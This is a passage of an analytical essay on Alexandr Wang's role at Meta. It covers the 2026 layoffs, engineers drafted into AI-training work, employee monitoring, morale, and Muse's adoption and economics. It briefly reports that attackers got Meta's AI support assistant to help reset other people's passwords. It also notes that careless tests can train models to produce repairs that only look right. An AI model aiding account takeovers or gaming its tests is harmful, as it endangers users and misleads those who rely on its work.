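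The remark about experience is fair, and Wang says much the same about himself. The "dead end" criticism seems less specific to him. LeCun had argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, so he would probably have disagreed with anyone Zuckerberg hired to build better ones. He also had a rival approach to promote.

Others also doubted Wang. In June 2026, Murphy wrote in *Inside Alexandr Wang's bid to revive Meta's AI edge*, a Financial Times profile republished by Ars Technica, that doubts remained about whether he could close the gap with Meta's rivals. She also mentioned the difficulty of Meta's internal politics and criticism of Wang's experience.

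Witman reported that Zuckerberg defended the appointment to Cheeky Pint, saying he had long considered Wang "the sharpest entrepreneur" of his generation and had needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs. This does not answer LeCun's criticism, because recruiting researchers is a different skill from judging their work, though Wang leaves much of the judging to his technical leads.

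Zuckerberg created Wang's job and put the existing research lab under him, so LeCun's complaint about the reporting line was really about Zuckerberg's decision. Wang was more responsible for the reorganisation of August 2025, which he led, and researchers who disliked the new arrangement could reasonably blame him for it. It came less than two months after the memo that set up MSL, and Goldman (2025), in *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*, described it as Meta reshuffling its AI organisation "once more".

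Several other prominent people have left since Wang arrived, including at least one executive he brought from Scale. Without knowing their reasons, it is hard to say how many left because of him.

### The layoffs of May 2026

In January 2026 Zuckerberg and his "top lieutenants" met at his compound in Hawaii and planned to reorganise the company around AI agents. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), an investigation by Katie Paul of Reuters, revealed the plan in August. Under Project OT (Organisation Transformation), agents would do much of the daily work, overseen by smaller groups of people. Executives looked at cutting many teams by as much as 60%, through layoffs and transfers, in two waves in May and November.

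Meta confirmed the two waves and the 60% figure, but said the figure applied to scenarios for certain teams and that it never meant to cut 60% of the company. That is believable, since planners often examine deeper cuts than they expect to make. However, one human resources executive projected layoffs at least as large as the ones three years earlier, when Meta cut about 25% of its staff.

Zuckerberg called off planning for November on the night of 19 May, only hours before the first wave. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs the next day, roughly 10% of its workforce. It had just told another 7,000 people that they were moving to AI work, in a memo from its head of personnel, Janelle Gale, that promised a "flatter" structure and "smaller teams". Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) reported the memo. Meta listed 75,472 employees at the end of June, including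 about 8,000 who were on their way out. So roughly one employee in five lost a job or moved to a new one:

(8,000 + 7,000) ÷ 75,472 ≈ 20%

Reuters does not name Wang in its account of the January meeting. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* gives more of the plan's history and names two other executives, Alex Schultz and Naomi Gleit, who had visited Asia and admired how start-ups there organised around AI. Wang was at an executive gathering in Hawaii around the time of the January meeting, but he dates it to the end of 2025, so it may have been a different meeting.

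One planning document called for "talent-dense" groups of staff, and talent density was the first principle in the memo Wang sent Zuckerberg in April 2025. The idea was already common in Silicon Valley, so the phrase is weak evidence that Wang influenced the plan and no evidence that he chose whom to lay off.

His division did stand to benefit. Meta intended to spend some of the savings on large pay packages for top AI engineers, TechSpot reported, citing people familiar with the planning. The savings look more important for those packages than for AI infrastructure, which The Straits Times said the cuts were paying for. If each of the 8,000 jobs cost Meta $500,000 a year, cutting them would save $4 billion, about 3% of the $130 billion or more that Meta plans to spend on chips and infrastructure in 2026. The same amount would pay 80 researchers $50 million a year each, the rate Ruoming Pang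 was reportedly getting.

### Drafted into Applied AI

Many of the people who kept their jobs were angry about their new work. In March 2026 Meta set up a unit called Applied AI Engineering to build what an internal memo called a "data engine" for improving its models. It has one team for interfaces and tools, and another for tasks, data collection and evaluations. The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division* reported that the unit would work alongside MSL. Maher Saba, who runs the unit, was previously a vice-president in the division that makes Meta's headsets and glasses. He reports to Bosworth, the chief technology officer, not to Wang.

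Saba first asked for volunteers. By April, as part of its preparations for layoffs, Meta was drafting leading engineers from across the company, according to Reuters' *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (2026). More followed in May, when Meta moved the 7,000 employees into four new units, including Applied AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta shifts 7,000 employees into four new AI units* (2026). By June Applied AI had about 6,500 people, nearly a tenth of those staying at Meta. Engineers had chosen their own teams for most of the company's history, and those who now had no choice called themselves "draftees".

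Much of their work was writing puzzles and programming exercises for AI models. For example, an engineer might write a short program with a bug, and a set of tests that the program passes only once the bug is fixed. The model attempts a repair many times, the tests show which attempts worked, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The exercises need a good programmer, because a careless test can train the model to produce repairs that only look right, but a good programmer may still hate writing them all week.

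Three employees anonymously told WIRED that the assignments were "soul-crushing", according to Futurism's *The Grunt Work Will Continue Until Morale Improves*. The Next Web's *'It's literally the gulag'* takes its title from another comment to WIRED. The comparison is a wild exaggeration from someone with a well-paid job, but employees said their only alternative was to leave, and they suspected that they were training their own replacements. Project OT later showed that this suspicion was partly correct.

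The transfers also hurt the teams people left. Orosz (2026), in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, argued that Meta had wrecked a successful engineering culture within weeks. He estimated that 30% to 50% of engineers on core product, infrastructure and security teams had been reassigned. *The Pulse* (Klaric, 2026), a later issue of his newsletter, gave a lower range of 20% to 30% for infrastructure and product engineers. Even the lower range is a large loss, and some teams lost the people who best understood their systems.

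On 30 May, attackers took over several Instagram accounts after finding that Meta's AI support assistant could help them reset other people's passwords. The Next Web linked the weak response to the loss of security staff. Major technical and security incidents at Meta rose 40% from the previous year, although Meta also blamed unchecked AI agents in its own posts.

Wang was more directly connected to this dispute than to the layoffs. The exercises were for training Meta's models, which he is responsible for, so he benefited if the unit did its job. According to IT之家's *强制抽调员工组建AI团队，Meta内部怨声载道* (2026), a Chinese report based largely on WIRED's, Zuckerberg also mentioned Wang's background in data labelling in a leaked recording when explaining why Meta used its own staff for the work. He said they were much more capable than contractors.

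The reference was awkward for engineers who had just been drafted into data labelling. Wang had built Scale on contractors who did such work for low pay, so the engineers could understandably have seen his influence in their new jobs. He may have advised Zuckerberg to use employees, but the recording does not establish that, and Saba and Bosworth ran the unit.

### The petition and the June meeting

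In April Meta also began recording its US employees' clicks, keystrokes and browsing activity to train AI agents to use computers. At first, employees could not opt out of the programme, called the Model Capability Initiative. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against it, and one office nicknamed it the "Employee Data Extraction Factory".

Only about 2% of the workforce signed the petition, but some who agreed with it probably didn't sign because Meta was laying people off. At an internal meeting, Zuckerberg defended the recording by arguing that AI models learn by watching "really smart people do things". In early June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for exemptions.

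Meta suspended the programme altogether on 22 June, after private conversations and performance data became accessible to everyone at the company. It said it had no indication that any employee had improperly looked at the data, but the exposure showed that the petitioners had been right to worry. Wang's models could have benefited from the recordings, because an agent like Muse has to use websites as a person does, but it is unclear whether MSL ever trained on them. None of the reports attributes the programme to Wang.

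In the second week of June, someone interrupted a livestream open to thousands of employees, swore, and demanded that the hosts pass on an insult to a senior AI executive. One of the speakers covered his face with his hands. WIRED heard a recording, and neither The Next Web nor IT之家 names the executive in its account of WIRED's report. The outburst is therefore good evidence of the anger in Applied AI, but not of whom most people there blamed.

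Meta's leaders acknowledged that things had gone badly. Bosworth told staff that the AI reorganisation had been "atrocious" and compared morale to that during the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when a political consultancy's misuse of Facebook users' data became public. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, spoke of the "insanity of this company". On 12 June Zuckerberg wrote to employees that the changes had "caused distress" and admitted mistakes.

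He promised no more company-wide layoffs in 2026, more money for team events and a limit on how many people one manager could have. He also suggested a company-wide AI hackathon, which employees openly hated. The limit was probably the most useful of these measures, because Applied AI had begun with up to 50 people per manager. Draftees still could not choose their work, but they might now have a manager they could take complaints to.

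### More than 200 direct reports

Wang's own team is much flatter than that. He told Senra that his researchers have already proved they can do excellent work, and that they need a good environment rather than a manager. He presents the arrangement as a stand against bureaucracy.

There is a good case for having few layers of management. Leading AI researchers can get another job within days, and few of them would leave OpenAI or Google to work under three layers of middle managers. A researcher who finds a serious problem with a model can also tell the person in charge directly, before anyone can soften the news.

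If Wang met each of 200 people alone for half an hour a month, the meetings would take 100 hours, well over half of a normal working month. Somebody would still have to settle disputes over computing power, notice when a new hire is struggling and decide who deserves a raise. The technical leads probably do much of this, without the title of manager and perhaps without the authority. Quiet researchers may go unnoticed under such a system, while outgoing ones with famous names may do very well.

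Applied AI's experience is some evidence against very flat structures. Besides Zuckerberg's limit, *Meta is begging some employees to step up and become managers again* (Hale, 2026) reported that Meta was looking for more managers for its AI work by 11 September. But Wang's researchers chose to join him and mostly know what they want to work on. The employees drafted into Applied AI had neither advantage, and would probably have been unhappy even with five people per manager. A fairer test would be how many researchers stay in TBD after their first large share awards have paid out.

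### Morale around the launch of Muse

Meta measures morale in a regular staff survey called Pulse. The share of favourable answers fell from 74% to 55% in the half-year survey, The Next Web reported on 31 August. A fall that large across a workforce of this size can't come only from a few jealous researchers. The survey took place before Muse came out on 8 September, so it doesn't show whether the product's popularity improved morale.

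Muse's success may have eased resentment more in some parts of Meta than in others. The fewer than 200 people who worked on it had an obvious reason to be pleased, but engineers writing exercises in Applied AI had less reason, unless the launch made their work seem worthwhile. The launch also could not restore the jobs lost in the May layoffs. Twenty-six employees have sued Meta, alleging that its AI systems singled out people on medical leave for those layoffs. Zuckerberg's promise of no further company-wide layoffs expires at the end of December.

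## How successful was Muse, and what explains it?

Muse gained American users faster than almost any other app, and a larger share of them came back than is usual for an AI app, but it probably hasn't earned Meta much money yet. Meta's promotion of Muse to its enormous audience is the most likely reason for most of the downloads, and people most likely stayed because of the agent itself. Wang's jokes on X may also have helped, though the main evidence for that is his own impression.

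### First place in the App Store

Muse started slowly by Meta's standards. Even so, it was second in the App Store's charts by 11 September, three days after its launch, according to Sunil (2026) in *Meta’s Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch*. A week later it overtook ChatGPT as the top free iPhone app in the United States, according to Hall (2026) in *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app*. It was also first on 22 September, when Revell (2026) covered it for Fox Business in *Meta's Muse becomes App Store's hottest download*.

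On Meta's 21 October earnings call, Zuckerberg said that Muse held first place almost every day. The remark appears in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), an abridged and partly machine-translated Chinese version of the call.

If 83,000 downloads are enough for second place in a country of more than 300 million people, first place doesn't require an enormous number either. The rankings also depend mostly on recent downloads, which puts older apps at a disadvantage. Most people who want ChatGPT already have it, so Muse could outrank it for weeks while having far fewer users.

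### From downloads to daily users

The app analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that Muse had 10.9 million downloads in its first 40 days, 10.2 million of them in the United States. Ammon News' *Meta’s Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (2026) reported that only 11 other apps had reached 10 million American downloads that quickly. Most were games, such as Pokémon GO, and the exceptions were Disney+ and Threads, Meta's rival to X.

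The same company's figures for other AI apps in their first 40 days in the United States are much lower. ChatGPT had 3.7 million downloads, Grok 500,000 and Claude 200,000, according to IT之家's *Meta AI助手Muse上线40天美国下载量破千万，仅11款应用曾达成该纪录* (2026). The comparison with ChatGPT overstates Muse's lead, because ChatGPT's app came out in May 2023, half a year after the website, when many people were already using ChatGPT in a browser. Worldwide, ChatGPT's app had about 15 million downloads in its first 40 days, more than Muse, but it was available in more countries.

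John Collison told Zuckerberg and Wang on Cheeky Pint that Muse might be the fastest-growing AI app so far. That was probably true for American downloads, but Collison is not neutral, because his company, Stripe, handles Muse's payments.

Zuckerberg told analysts on the October call that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). That is surprisingly close to the number of downloads. Either nearly everyone who downloaded the app set up an agent, or many people set one up on the web or in WhatsApp. The second explanation is more plausible, because apps usually lose people at sign-up.

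Fewer people use Muse regularly. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, published a few weeks after the launch, cites internal Meta data indicating that more than 4 million people used Muse in some way each week. More than 3 million of them gave it at least one instruction. The rest may only have read what Muse sent them.

Zuckerberg said that by 21 October about a quarter of the people who had set up Muse used it on any given day. That is about 2.5 million of 10 million people, which matches Sensor Tower's estimate of daily users on 16 October, up 15% in a week. Meta can count its users directly, while Sensor Tower estimates them from outside, so the agreement makes both figures more believable.

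Sensor Tower also estimated retention, the share of new users who are still using an app after a certain time:

| | After 7 days | After 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Muse (US) | 30% | 23% |
| Average of rival AI apps | 19% | 16% |

Muse kept about 30% of its new users after one week, compared with 19% for its competitors. After two weeks the figures were 23% and 16%, so Muse's lead shrank from 11 percentage points to 7. Of the users who remained after the first week, Muse kept about 77% for another week, while its rivals kept about 84%. These figures are rough because they come from rounded estimates, but Muse seems to have gained its advantage in the first few days, when novelty helps most. Retention after three months would be a much better test, but Muse was only six weeks old in October.

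Zuckerberg made the stronger claim that Muse was at "more than twice the level that Threads started at". In Osmonbekov's article, the quote follows the number of people who had set up Muse, but in 东方财富网's translation it refers to retention. He must have meant retention, because Threads had 100 million sign-ups within five days of its launch in 2023.

### An 11% rise in the share price

Meta's shares rose 11.43% on Monday 21 September and closed at $741.25. Dina attributed the rise to Muse, which had overtaken ChatGPT and Claude in Apple's download rankings. Ken Gawrelski, an analyst at Wells Fargo, had also raised his share price target from $640 to $796 that morning. He wrote that Meta "now has a story to tell" about AI, and he saw subscriptions from heavy users as a possible source of further gains.

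Forbes estimated that the rise made Zuckerberg, who owns roughly 13% of Meta, about $25 billion richer in a day. The whole company therefore gained roughly $190 billion in value:

$25 billion ÷ 0.13 ≈ $192 billion

After two weeks, no forecast of Muse's own sales could justify that sum. Investors had spent the year asking what Meta was getting for its AI spending, and many probably took Muse as a sign that the rest of it might pay off too.

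Meta's shares were up only 5.7% for the year by 21 October, according to the Associated Press report *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). Without that Monday's gain, and with everything else unchanged, they would have been down about 5%. They rose another 2.9% in after-hours trading on 21 October, after Meta published its results.

Two days after the September jump, Asaf Gilad wrote in Globes that Muse had been downloaded millions of times, but that experts warned its financial model was still unclear and revenue might take a long time to come.

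### What 10 million users are worth

Muse must have contributed little to Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, because it carries no advertising and was available for only the last 23 days of the quarter. Meta took in $64.6 billion that quarter, 26% more than a year earlier. Advertising accounted for $63.1 billion of this. Meta's apps brought in another $1.1 billion, mostly from paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions, and its headsets and glasses brought in $443 million. Reports of the earnings call don't give subscriber or revenue figures for Muse.

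The possible range is easy to work out, however. Suppose Muse has exactly 10 million users and some of them pay for the $20 plan all year. If 1% pay, Meta has 100,000 subscribers and earns:

100,000 × $20 × 12 = $24 million a year

The last column of the table shows the monthly income from the $20 plan divided by all 10 million users. This is the most Meta could spend per user each month on running Muse without making a loss.

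| Share who pay | Yearly income at $20 a month | Yearly income at $100 a month | Break-even cost per user on the $20 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $24 million | $120 million | $0.20 |
| 5% | $120 million | $600 million | $1.00 |
| 10% | $240 million | $1.2 billion | $2.00 |

The real cost per user isn't public, but Zuckerberg told analysts that Muse uses a great deal of computing power. An agent that browses shops, reads emails and keeps working overnight could easily cost more than $2 a month. At a hypothetical $5 a month per user, Meta would spend $600 million a year on 10 million users, and a quarter of them would have to subscribe at $20 a month to cover it.

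Zuckerberg expects Muse to use computing power at least ten times more efficiently within a year. Serving the same 10 million users would then cost $60 million, and Meta could break even if only 2.5% of them subscribed. He thinks Muse could be highly profitable within a few years if efficiency keeps improving at a similar pace. The business therefore depends at least as much on Meta reducing Muse's computing costs as on customers paying for it.

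Subscriptions bring in little compared with Meta's capital spending, which pays for lasting equipment such as servers and data centres. Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on this in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. Even $240 million in subscription revenue would be less than 0.2% of that, and Meta earns as much from advertising in about eight hours. Muse accounts for only part of the spending, because the same equipment trains Meta's models and chooses the posts and ads that people see. But Meta can't justify spending on this scale with subscriptions from 10 million people. In the third quarter its free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for equipment, was minus $2.1 billion.

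Zuckerberg proposes to make money from Muse by charging businesses a commission when the agent helps them make a sale. Most people would use Muse for free, while heavy users and companies would pay for subscriptions. People could also choose to connect Muse to Meta's other apps to personalise the posts and ads they see there, which would indirectly help Meta's advertising business.

He told analysts that Meta earns "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American user of its apps. He expects Muse to bring in more per user than the apps do, as Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, also reported. That is a very high target. Suppose Meta wants $300 a year from each user and charges shops a fee of 3%, a figure invented for the example:

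$300 ÷ 0.03 = $10,000 of purchases a year

The average purchase through Muse is a little over $200, so each user would have to make almost 50 purchases a year, or nearly one a week. A higher fee or subscription income would lower that number, but people would still have to let Muse do a large part of their shopping. Wang, who is presumably not a typical customer, already does something like this. He told Cheeky Pint that his own Muse, which he calls Oiler, buys him obscure teas from farms in Taiwan and Japan every week.

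Some early signs are encouraging. Shopping is the most common use of Muse, and more than a quarter of users shop with it. In the first week Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits because people were buying more than either company had expected. Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, told Meta it had never seen so much traffic from another service's connectors.

Shops may be harder to win over than shoppers, as Amazon's block suggests. Meta is working with Walmart and Shopify, which provides software for online shops, on a standard called the Personal Agent Protocol that would let a customer's agent deal directly with a shop's agent. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, said adoption "will likely be uneven". The plan was clearer in October than when Gilad wrote about it, but revenue still looked distant. According to 东方财富网's summary of the call, AI may begin to add revenue in 2027,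 with large-scale sales later.

Meta has since added a device, which MacRumors' *Meta Launches $299 Muse Charm* (2026) described as a wearable controlled mainly by voice, with a small touchscreen for the agent's mascot. It went on sale on 3 December through Muse and in Meta's shops, according to Meta's *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026). A million sales would bring in $299 million, more than the subscriptions in the $20 column, but much of that would go on making the devices. Zuckerberg said in October that Meta doesn't price its hardware to make large profits.

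### Wang's memes

Globes credits Wang with Muse's rapid rise to the top of the rankings, and one of its headlines calls him a meme lover. The memes are mostly about Jolly, Muse's fluffy, rosy-cheeked mascot. After the launch, Wang began posting pictures and jokes about Jolly on X, and other people shared many of them. Globes describes the posting as almost out of control.

Wang told David Senra that he hadn't entirely planned it. A joke would come to him in a meeting or over dinner with colleagues, and he would feel he had to post it. He thinks the internet rewards risk and surprise. Friedman joked at an internal meeting that he had expected to learn about Muse's users from the posts, but had mostly learned what Wang was thinking.

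Wang believes the memes increased Muse's growth but admits this is hard to trace. If he is right, downloads should have jumped within hours of his most popular posts, and an unusual number of new users should have come from X. App makers routinely track which link or ad brought someone to the store, so Meta may have some of this information, but Wang didn't offer any.

The timing fits loosely, since Muse started slowly and reached first place after Wang had begun posting. But Meta was also advertising in the same weeks, and early users were telling their friends. The size of the growth is a bigger problem for his theory. Muse averaged 255,000 American downloads a day over its first 40 days. If one in every hundred people who saw a meme downloaded the app, which seems generous, about 25 million new people would have had to see one every day to explain all the downloads. Explaining just a tenth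 of them would still have required 2.5 million new viewers a day.

The memes could have mattered more at the beginning. When 83,000 downloads are enough for second place, a few tens of thousands of enthusiasts on X can move an app up the chart. Journalists then write about the chart, and people who have never heard of Wang see the articles. Wang also made Meta's AI work look fun, which Llama 4 had not. That may have impressed journalists and investors more than it increased downloads.

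Wang also thinks his competitors advertise badly. He complained to Senra that Anthropic's billboards were all about Anthropic, and said he didn't understand an OpenAI advertisement with two people sitting at a table. He said an AI company has millions of real examples of what its product can do for people and should simply show them. The advice is sensible, but a picture of Jolly doesn't follow it closely.

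### Meta's reach and advertising

More than 3.6 billion people use at least one of Meta's apps every day, and Meta can promote a new product to them at little cost. If this reach explains Muse's success, almost any decent app from Meta should gain users quickly at launch, and downloads should rise with promotion. Retention should be mediocre, because advertising brings in people who are only mildly curious.

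Muse's downloads fit the explanation that Meta's promotion through its other apps helped it grow. The last app before Muse to reach 10 million American downloads in 40 days was Threads, which Meta had promoted the same way. Meta also bought a lot of advertising for Muse. Sensor Tower estimates that Muse accounted for 23% of Meta's advertising spending in September and 39% in October. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reports that Muse also rose from 73rd to 21st among American brands by the number of times people saw its ads. It notes that the spending percentages don't show how many dollars Meta spent.

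The advertising may partly result from Muse's success. Muse reached first place in September, before its share of the advertising grew in October, and companies tend to spend more on a product that is already selling. The 3.6 billion figure is also worldwide, while only people in the United States and Canada could use Muse at that point. Even so, 23% of Meta's advertising is a lot for an app that came out on the eighth of the month. A start-up with an equally good agent could not have bought nearly as much advertising.

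Meta's reach does not explain Muse's retention. Muse kept a larger share of its new users than other AI apps did and, according to Zuckerberg, more than twice the share Threads kept at the start. Meta promoted both apps heavily, so something else must explain the difference. The comparison is rough because people use a social network and a personal agent for different reasons, but it is the closest available to a controlled test of Meta's reach.

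### The agent and its models

People should return to a good product and trust it with more over time, and its growth should build after launch as they recommend it to others. Muse's growth did build, from 83,000 iPhone downloads in the first few days to an average of 255,000 a day across both app stores. More than five weeks after launch, its daily audience was still growing by 15% a week, though advertising must have contributed by bringing in new users.

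Purchases through Muse are better evidence of its success than app opens, because letting a new agent spend $200 takes some trust. A funny mascot or a free download doesn't easily explain those purchases.

Part of Muse's high retention may come from the messages it sends when it finishes a job or notices a change. These give people a reason to open the app again, unlike a chatbot that mostly waits for questions. About a million weekly users gave Muse no instructions, which suggests that visits prompted by its messages are common. Those visits count as use, but they don't prove that the agent did its jobs well.

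Wang was mainly responsible for Meta's models, and his team spent months training one for errands and holding it back until it passed every row of the spreadsheet. That work explains Muse's success more convincingly than Meta's place in the general rankings does. If the strongest model won the most loyal users, ChatGPT and Claude should have kept at least as many of theirs as Muse did, but they kept fewer.

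Muse Wonder did not contribute to the early rise, because Meta announced it in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) more than three weeks after Muse first topped the chart. Zuckerberg told analysts that the new model had improved answers, activity and retention. He may be right, but he spoke only nine days after its release, so nobody could yet have measured two-week retention.

### Timing and a free product

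OpenClaw had shown people what a personal agent could do, but it disappointed many of them by breaking down. If good timing explains Muse's success, other agents should have grown quickly in the same months. The attention that Instinct's agent attracted in August supports this a little, but it is hard to say more without download figures for Instinct and others. Timing probably helps to explain Muse's lead over ChatGPT's first 40 days, because the people who downloaded Muse in 2026 had had almost four years to get used to talking to an AI.

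A free product should attract many users, few of whom pay, and leave its maker with a large bill. Muse has many users and a large bill, but its number of paying subscribers is unknown. Free access can't explain why Muse did better than ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, because people can use those for free too. It explains more of Muse's advantage over OpenClaw, whose software was free but whose users generally had to pay for the AI model behind it and often bought a Mac mini as well.

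Meta can afford to give away an expensive agent because advertising pays for it, at least for now. But it has been careful about releasing Muse in more countries while each user costs so much to serve. *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Muse reached the United Kingdom on 24 November, with support for local shops and travel services.

The British launch could help separate these explanations. Meta had its promotion ready from the first day, and British users of X had already had Jolly for two months. If Muse climbed the British chart immediately and then lost users quickly, promotion and novelty would look more important than they do in the American figures. A slow start followed by steady growth would suggest that users were recommending it to each other.
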